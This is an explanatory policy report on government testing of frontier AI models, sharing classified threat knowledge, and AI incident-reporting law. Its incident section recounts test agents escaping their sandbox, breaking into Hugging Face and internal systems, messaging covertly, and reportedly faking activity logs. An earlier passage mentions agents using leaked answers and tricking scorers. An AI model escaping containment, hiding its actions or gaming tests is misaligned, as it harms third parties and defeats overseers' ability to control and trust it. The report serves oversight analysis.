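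The companies wrote both accounts and chose the examples, so the accounts probably show cooperation at its best. Both describe improvements to safeguards, not decisions to hold a model back. The main public evidence of such decisions is VandeHei's unattributed report that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

### Published results on hacking

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to make the weights public by 27 July. The American and British institutes published joint results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

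One test used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

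The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. In one attempt out of ten, Kimi K3 took over the whole network.

Three months earlier, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish the same network. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The model also solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

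The tests don't always rank models in the same order. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives these scores:

| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

Mythos Preview is far ahead at turning a known flaw into an attack, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on the puzzles. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is a little lower here than the 24% in the joint report two weeks later, so a gap of two or three points between publications doesn't mean much.

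None of these tests required secret knowledge. The browser benchmark and the original puzzles came from universities. The British institute built the network and, judging by its description, did not copy any real target.

### Published results on biology

CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models, though it answered fewer than other Chinese models. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether its answers are accurate. To check accuracy, CAISI would need someone who knows the right answers, and for the most dangerous questions that person would probably be a weapons specialist.

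UK AISI has tested models' knowledge of chemistry and biology. It reports that people with doctorates or similar experience scored 48% on its chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions, and that the best models now beat these experts by as much as 60%. It also tested whether AI helps beginners. With AI, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

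Having a plan for making a virus is far from being able to make one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to carry out molecular biology tasks. Half had only the internet, and half also had AI models from mid-2025. The AI group had no statistically significant advantage in completing all the core steps towards making a virus, though it did better on 16 of 17 measures. One likely reason for the modest effect is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls such skills one of the main barriers that keep novices from making biological threats. The trial offers much less reassurance about the models of late 2026 than about the mid-2025 models it tested.

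### From a score to a risk

The British government warned in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the results of the institute's first trends report were not "an assessment of real-world AI risks today". To estimate risk from test scores, officials also have to judge who is likely to use the model for harm, what defences those people would face, and how much damage they could do.

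Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts shows how much these judgements matter. The simulated network had no defenders, no security software to stop an intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Its designers had built in a route to the end, and the model started with access to the network. The two institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone has given it access.

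But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The first few failures would alert the staff of a well-watched network, though possibly nobody would notice them on a small clinic's network. The 10% is a rough guess, since one success in ten trials is compatible with a true rate of under 1% or over 40%.

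UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears to be. A test with a modest budget may therefore give a fairly good estimate of what a petty criminal could do with the model, but a poor estimate of what a foreign intelligence service could do. Civilian testers can raise the limit, but they need the security agencies to tell them how much a real attacker would spend.

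The risk assessment also depends on timing. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes AISI's conclusion that defenders have "a short window to prepare". A flaw that a hospital would take a year to fix is therefore a bigger risk than one it can fix in a week, even if the same model found both.

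### Same score, different risk

Two agencies can therefore accept the same test result but disagree about the danger. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the NSA might consider the risk to military networks, whose staff watch for intruders all day, while CISA might consider the risk to rural hospitals, which may have no such staff.

The best-known real case is the American government's treatment of Mythos. According to SecureWorld's *Mythos 5 Export Ban Signals New Rules for AI Vulnerability Tools*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the NSA reportedly kept an exemption to keep using Mythos, and Commerce tried to keep the technology away from foreigners. SecureWorld calls these positions incoherent, and The Next Web (2026) also describes them as contradictory.

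The positions are easier to reconcile than they seem. DiMolfetta explains that the Pentagon applied its label after Anthropic refused to relax its limits on some military uses. The label was a judgement about the supplier more than about the model's hacking ability. The NSA and Commerce seem to agree that the model is very good at finding flaws, and it makes sense for a government to want to use such a tool and keep it from its rivals. The positions still clashed in practice, since parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute.

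Officials have also described one test very differently. Senator Mark Warner, citing the NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, said Mythos could "break into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified weaknesses quickly but had not necessarily exploited them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic's Mythos Finds Critical Flaws in Classified US Systems*. Defenders can repair weaknesses if they learn of them first, but an intruder who can already exploit them is an emergency. Without the test results, outsiders can't tell which description was more accurate.

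Companies also make this kind of judgement. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who pointed out that the two models performed about equally on a range of hacking benchmarks. The ExploitBench results weaken that argument but don't settle it.

### Time, secrecy and staff

The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. The British work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months. CAISI and UK AISI published their joint report on Kimi K3 a week after the model's release and called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests, which they attributed to how the model was hosted, and estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark.

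A model can also change after its test. UK AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts, compared with three for the earlier version. It also completed a second simulated network, which the earlier version had failed to do, in three out of ten attempts. Anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the capabilities of the company's newer version.

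Testing can continue after day 30. CAISI's agreements cover released models, and OpenAI says that continuing work finds more than a single check before launch. Later testing helps with problems a company can still fix, as with ChatGPT Agent. It doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. In August 2026 the White House told major developers that its testing programme would exclude open-weight models.

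Secret tests raise a different problem, because outsiders cannot repeat them. But there is good reason to keep some questions private even when no state secret is involved, because models learn from the internet, where answers to public tests end up. CAISI searched its own records and found AI agents that had used leaked solutions or tricked the scoring system. UK AISI found cheating in all its hacking evaluations.

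Private tests can also correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, some of which were private. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the unflattering ones afterwards. It also published its scores and described its methods, which gives critics some basis for challenging its findings.

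The classified benchmark offers outsiders much less. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision.

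This would be an improvement, since a second team with clearances could rerun a test and spot a bad question. But the centres wouldn't be fully independent. They work under contract for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong.

The proposal would also help with the shortage of people who have both a clearance and the skill to test a frontier model. If VandeHei is right that only the NSA has the staff to red-team the top models, the other members of TRAINS can advise on tests but can't replace the NSA's testers. The agencies could save their cleared specialists for the work that needs them and do the rest in the open, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. AI can also do some of the work, as when CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find that system's own flaws.

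## How can classified knowledge reach people without clearance?

Most of the people who could act on a secret warning about an AI model, such as the model's engineers or the staff of a water company, have no clearance. A security agency can rewrite the information so that they are allowed to read it, or clear a few of them to read the original. If it will do neither, it can still give them something derived from the secret, such as a test question or a verdict without the evidence behind it.

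### Tearlines

ODNI's 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination* sets the American rules for tearlines, which must give the substance of a secret report without identifying "sensitive sources, methods, or other operational information". A tearline's facts and judgements must also match the original, so the author may omit details but not invent a cover story.

Reports containing threat information should normally come with a tearline, a less classified version that can be shared more widely. Recipients can ask for one if it is missing and can propose the wording. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or their infrastructure. It has to justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. The Federation of American Scientists (2012) links the directive that sets these rules to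 the intelligence reform law of 2004.

In the invented pump case, a signals agency overheard hackers describing a prompt that got a model to produce attack code. The tester might propose this tearline: "Ask for controller code while posing as a maintenance contractor." That would tell the tester what to test without mentioning an intercept. The agency might still refuse if the trick was so unusual that only one group had discussed it.

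Authors may leave eight kinds of information out of a tearline, among them counterintelligence, sensitive compartmented information and material that a foreign government has restricted. Much of what a signals agency knows about foreign hackers probably falls into these categories, and the rest can be too weak to act on. When an unevaluated report names an American target or a method of attack, the tearline must rate the source's credibility. The directive describes two ratings, "undetermined" and "potentially credible", and either would give a regulator little basis for delaying a product worth billions of dollars.

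Civilian bodies also can't ask for a tearline from a report they don't know exists. Only the heads of intelligence agencies can take an unresolved dispute to the Director of National Intelligence, so CAISI would need one of them to do so on its behalf.

Agencies can avoid some of this by writing for a wide readership from the start. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) gives a role in this to analysts, intelligence collectors and the officers who handle releases. An analyst who expects AI testers to read a report can describe the attack technique in one paragraph and how the agency learned of it in another, which may be the only one that needs to stay secret. This takes less work than rewriting the report later, but the analyst has to know that such readers exist.

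### Clearances, briefings and secure rooms

A regulator or company engineer with a clearance can read the original report and question the analyst who wrote it, but can't share the classified details with uncleared colleagues. For example, a cleared manager at an AI company who learns that a foreign service relies on a particular jailbreak can't tell uncleared engineers why they should block it. Clearances also normally go only to US citizens, which rules out many of the people who build frontier models.

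Clearances are also slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the clearance system to its list of high-risk programmes in 2018. The backlog of background investigations peaked that year at about 725,000 and later shrank, but in late 2024 the fastest 90% of Top Secret clearances still took around eight months on average. If a company waits for the 30-day review under the June order before applying for clearances, its staff will probably get them long after the model is on sale.

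The NSA may also use clearances to restrict what companies do. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the agency was considering requiring clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. Reuters could not establish whether this would become a formal rule or who would enforce it. Such a requirement would let the government decide which of a company's researchers could work on secrets that originated in the company.

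One-time briefings are faster. In an emergency, the 2009 order on classification lets an agency head disclose classified information to people without clearance if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. The information stays classified. Agencies can also grant temporary clearances. In 2013, after a long series of attacks on American banks' websites, the FBI brought bank security staff into more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference about who was responsible.

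A bank can learn from a briefing like that which threat to deal with first. But the audience leaves without the documents and may have no way to ask about something that turns up a week later. A regulator can't cite the briefing in a published decision either.

Testers can also keep the classified information in a secure room and bring the model there. Weapons specialists can ask it real questions and compare its answers with what they know. Agencies have to repeat the process for each new model, and the developer still can't see the questions its model answered badly.

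### Stand-ins for secret tests

A stand-in test uses harmless material that calls for similar skills. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wrote questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. In the system card (safety document) for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, Anthropic reports that the model scored 60% on these questions, up from 52% for Opus 4.5. People with biology doctorates scored 14% on some of the same questions.

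Engineers without clearances can run such a test and discuss every answer, but the score is hard to interpret. Anthropic expects a model that scores badly to be useless for creative weapons work. It doesn't know what score should cause alarm, so it doesn't treat the test as strong evidence that a model is safe. It also worries that if each model improves only slightly on the last, people could fail to notice when one becomes dangerous.

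A security agency could run the stand-in test and its own secret test on the same ten or so models. It could then tell civilian testers the stand-in score at which the secret results became worrying. This would reveal a little about the secret test, and the comparison would become unreliable if developers began training their models on the stand-in.

### The nuclear classifier

In 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. It is the best documented attempt to turn classified knowledge into something an AI company can use.

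In April 2024, NNSA specialists started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of such tests, the agency gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which were signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it, and the team used it to build the classifier.

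The NNSA and Anthropic could not share their best examples for testing the classifier, because the agency's knowledge was classified and Anthropic's real conversations were private. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. The classifier labelled the prompts, the NNSA checked the labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

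Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations itself and does not publish the results of the NNSA's tests, which have stayed secret. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives the company "only high-level metrics and guidance", so Anthropic largely has to rely on the agency's assessment of how much the company's models could help someone build a bomb.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries, never flagged a harmless one, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons query. The misses were 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) must have been weapons queries. If the test used a little over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts in the long run could still make no mistakes on a sample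 of 80.

The false alarm rate matters because dangerous conversations are rare in real use. Suppose that 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them are dangerous. The classifier should catch nine or ten of those, but with a false alarm rate of 1% it would also flag about 1,000 harmless ones.

The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice, but gives no detection rate for real conversations.

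Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the company's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". Khlaaf argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a fair objection to the claim that the classifier prevents a known danger, since the test results that might show such a danger are secret. But the classifier sorts conversations by topic, so it could still alert the company to someone trying to build a weapon even if the model couldn't provide useful information.

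Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. A civilian regulator could also require developers to run such a tool, and could check its error rates without learning why any indicator was on the list.

However, the arrangement depends on good relations. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The NNSA then said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

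### Bank tests and airport secrets

British bank regulators faced a similar problem a decade earlier. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to test whether large financial firms could withstand the attackers most likely to target them. An accredited intelligence company studies who might attack a particular bank and how. Accredited testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a few of the bank's staff know about the test. At the launch, the Bank of England said the scheme would use both government and commercial intelligence.

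The regulator sees where the bank's defences failed and can hold the bank to a repair plan. The evidence is a break-in that the testers carried out, so the regulator doesn't need to see intercepted communications. The Bank of England also publishes common weaknesses without naming the firms.

An AI regulator could copy most of CBEST. Cleared specialists would write attack scenarios, and uncleared testers would try them on a model. If the model helped with an attack, the regulator could show the developer the transcript. But the scenarios would be only as good as the intelligence behind them, and a regulator who had never seen that intelligence couldn't tell whether the most important scenario was missing. CBEST tests also take months, longer than the June order allows.

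American aviation has a legal category between public and classified, called Sensitive Security Information. It includes airport security plans, screening procedures and weaknesses in scanning equipment. Airline and airport staff who need this information can read it without a clearance, though the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may require a background check. Anyone who leaks it can be fined.

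The regulator and the companies can therefore read the same rule and argue about it, and the TSA can enforce it even though passengers never see it. A similar category for AI would let every developer know why a model had failed a review. This would address the complaint that rivals can't learn from each other's mistakes, but the public still wouldn't see the reasons. It would also help only once a security agency agreed to release the information in unclassified form.

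The label "Sensitive Security Information" is easy to misuse. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the TSA was about to take marshals off some overnight flights to save money. He had learned this from an unmarked text message. The agency fired him in 2006 for disclosing Sensitive Security Information, but formally applied the label to the message only afterwards. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law could protect the disclosure.

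### Verdicts without reasons

An agency reveals the least when it announces only its conclusion. The letter that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 came close to this. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company found a report that it believed was behind the decision, and argued that other public models could do the same things. If it had the wrong report, its argument did not address the government's actual concern.

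The two sides disagreed about what officials had told the company. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that Anthropic had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

The secret hacking threshold could produce many more such verdicts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) pointed out that the June order doesn't specify what will determine the threshold or how much of this officials will make public.

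Even a bare verdict reveals something about a secret threshold. Suppose the NSA scores hacking ability from 1 to 100 and has secretly set the threshold at 68. It tells a developer only whether a model is "above" the threshold, which includes a score of exactly 68, or below it. The developer knows its models' scores and can submit a version at any level. It first submits one with a score in the middle of the range, then uses each verdict to halve the range that remains.

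| Score submitted | Verdict | Possible thresholds left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Below | 51–100 |
| 75 | Above | 51–75 |
| 63 | Below | 64–75 |
| 69 | Above | 64–69 |
| 66 | Below | 67–69 |
| 68 | Above | 67–68 |
| 67 | Below | 68 |

Seven well-placed verdicts are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. Six can distinguish only 64.

A real developer would find this harder because it wouldn't know its exact score on a secret test. If its estimates could be off by five points either way, it would learn little more after the third or fourth verdict. But the White House order doesn't limit how often developers can ask about a model still under development. Models pass through many versions in training, and several companies could pool their verdicts.

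More detailed answers would reveal the threshold sooner. With three grades, such as "well below", "close" and "above", a developer might need only five answers to find it. If an official told the developer that its model was four points short, one answer would be enough. An agency that wants to keep the threshold secret should therefore give no scores and refuse to judge a series of nearly identical versions of a model.

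It can give more detail about the model itself. Telling a developer that its model "writes working attacks on browsers but gets lost inside a large network" would help the developer improve its safeguards without revealing the threshold, though it would reveal something about what the test covers. The test questions need more protection than the threshold, because a developer that has them can train a model to pass. Someone who learns only that the threshold is 68 could hold a model at 67 to avoid review, but would learn little about how to attack anything.

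### Too much secrecy, and the case for caution

Official reviews have long found that the US government classifies too much. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that security rules encouraged over-classification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew. The same year, a senior Pentagon security official told a congressional hearing that perhaps half of all classified information didn't need to be classified. In 2006 the GAO examined 111 classified Pentagon documents and questioned the classification of 29.

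That sample was small and not random, and none of these reviews looked at AI, but they suggest that good rules aren't enough. ODNI's *ICD 710* directs intelligence staff to use the lowest appropriate classification "in all cases". But an official can lose a career for releasing too much and rarely faces consequences for marking a harmless page "Secret". The same incentives presumably affect the people who decide what an AI developer may read.

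Security agencies still have good reasons to be careful. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both had clearances when they carried out two of the largest recent American intelligence leaks, so each additional person given clearance adds some risk. Foreign governments may also stop sharing secrets if their material appears in a company's test plan.

Pieces of information that are harmless on their own can also expose a source when combined. Suppose the agency in the pump case sends out three tearlines. In the first it asks the tester to try pump controllers, in the second it warns water companies about logins from a particular hosting firm, and in the third it asks the developer to check accounts opened in March. The agency doesn't mention an intercept in any of them, but a member of the hacking group who sees all three may remember the one conversation in which all those things came up.

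A tester who asks the agency for one more detail can't see what the agency has already told the water companies, so the agency may have a good reason for a refusal that looks absurd to the tester.

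## Where does a report of an AI incident go?

Unlike tearlines, which carry information out of a security agency, incident reports start inside the company that knows what its model did. They reach a security agency only if the company contacts it directly or a civilian office passes them on. In the United States that office is usually a state one, because Congress has not passed a law requiring AI developers to report incidents.

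### Who must report what

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act sets two reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, fills in the details of Article 55.

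| Law | Report goes to | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| EU Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | August 2026 on paper |
| EU Article 55 and code | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

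The EU has moved to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, so Article 73 may rarely apply until then. New York's short deadline is one of the main differences between its law and California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

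- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out that behaviour

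This leaves out some events that a security agency would want to know about. If a foreign service copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer wouldn't have to tell California. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, New York's law will have the same gap because it uses the same definition, as does a similar law in Illinois. The European code is stricter. Its signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

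A Californian report can also be very short. It has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and indicate whether the company was using the model internally. New York will require the same four things, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An NSA analyst reading such a report would probably not learn how the incident happened.

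### Where the report goes next

California receives reports through a confidential portal on the web page of its Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). The staff are therefore used to dealing with cyber attacks, but they don't work for an intelligence agency. The office must review every report from a developer. The office or the state's attorney general may then send the report to the federal government, but neither has to. Before sending it, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's security and national security.

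Developers are required to report an incident to the police or a similar body only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must do so within 24 hours. Each developer decides which authority is suitable, so one might call the FBI and another a county sheriff.

Large developers also send California a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. These summaries may well be more useful to a security agency than the incident reports, since companies often use stronger models in-house than any on sale. But the clause that lets officials pass on incident reports doesn't mention the summaries, and under another clause only staff with a specific need to know may see them. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because the federal government is most able to act on a national security risk.

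Members of the public can't get any of these documents through California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the emergency services office must publish an annual report with anonymised totals, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. SB 53 doesn't entitle the company to a reply. If the office forwards a report to the federal government, the office has no right to learn the outcome either. If the NSA links the incident to a foreign intelligence service, that finding will probably be classified.

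New York's final law sends incident reports to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature originally planned to send them to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the new office as having broad powers to make and enforce rules. The law closely follows California's, so passing a report to a federal agency will presumably be optional in New York too.

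In Europe, a national authority that receives an Article 73 report must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days. Article 55 sets no such deadline for the AI Office. Neither article requires anyone to inform an intelligence service, and national security remains a matter for the member states. Article 78 requires recipients to keep reports confidential, but Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. A European report about an American model could therefore reach an American regulator, but Article 78(5) doesn't mention intelligence services.

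### The Hugging Face incident

The best test of these channels so far came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its products, and their environment was meant to be cut off from the internet. They got out and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the hacking test.

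OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's chronology. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents overloaded an internal software service. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation, closed some of the security holes and told JFrog, which makes the software, about a flaw. The leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed, and within days the agents had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

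Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but the public did not yet know whose agent it was. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in its own systems. Its staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day, and by 21 July OpenAI had told Hugging Face and the public.

That was quick, once OpenAI knew. Counted from the alarm, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, the European code's five-day deadline on 24 July and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. But OpenAI seems to have had no clear legal duty to report to any of them. New York's law was not yet in force. According to Mission Local, an official of California's emergency services office told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Executive Order 14409 did not require the company to tell CISA or the NSA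 either, because everything the order offers developers is voluntary.

Whether the European reporting duty applied is harder to judge. It covers models that a company puts on the European market, and the model that did most of the damage was for internal research only. However, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. If OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, the office would have had to keep the report confidential.

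It is unclear whether California's rules cover the incident. Nobody was hurt, so it could only be the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena went through the conditions for this kind in July. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, but the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The test was arguably not "designed to elicit" an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was the materially higher catastrophic risk, because the harm fell far short of mass death or a billion dollars of damage.

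New evidence on the first condition came out 16 days after the hearing. Mission Local says that, according to the research group METR, the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks much more like deceiving the developer, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena seem right in their broader objection that a company should not have to show that a model was deceptive before reporting an incident, because officials need the report to find that out.

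State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill. The company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### What the August reports added

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another research group, published a 91-page analysis of how the agents behaved. Together, the two documents showed that the incident was much bigger than OpenAI had first described.

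About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, when people had assumed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)).

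A regulator would also have asked about OpenAI's own conduct. The outside reviewers had agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were or how effectively it had investigated them. Fortune says their review covered 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says it began on 26 June. Either way, it left out late May, when an OpenAI team first saw the warning signs.

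The public seems to have learned far more from these voluntary reports than SB 53 would have required OpenAI to tell the state. But OpenAI chose the reviewers and set the limits of their work. A security agency reading the reports would learn much about what such AI agents can do but little about whether OpenAI could stop them next time.

### Subpoenas

A government that can't rely on a reporting duty can still demand documents. Attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026)). Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the start of October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

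The federal route is through the FTC, whose subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI asked for documents on safety incidents, among other things. Later in October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, Axios reported. To act on an incident, the FTC has to connect it with an unfair or deceptive business practice, so an escaped agent alone may not be enough. The case would be stronger if the company had told customers that its tests were secure while its engineers were warning that they weren't.

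An FTC subpoena can get much more information from a company than an incident report does. The agency can demand internal emails, drafts and the dates when managers learned of a problem, and it can go to court if the company refuses. The FTC must keep what it collects confidential, but it may share the material with other law enforcement agencies that promise to do the same. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service was involved in an incident could therefore go more easily to the FBI, which is a law enforcement agency, than to the NSA. In the other direction, a company holding classified test results from the NSA couldn't simply give them to FTC lawyers who lack security clearances.

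Forcing companies to disclose incidents is slow, though, and they resist it. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had held back details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company". The complaint says that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). No court has tested these claims yet. If the number is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small part of what the company knew.

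### Does fear of enforcement keep companies quiet?

OpenAI disclosed an incident that it was apparently not obliged to report, and within four months it faced several state investigations, a federal one and a lawsuit. A lawyer at another AI company could conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents voluntarily. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

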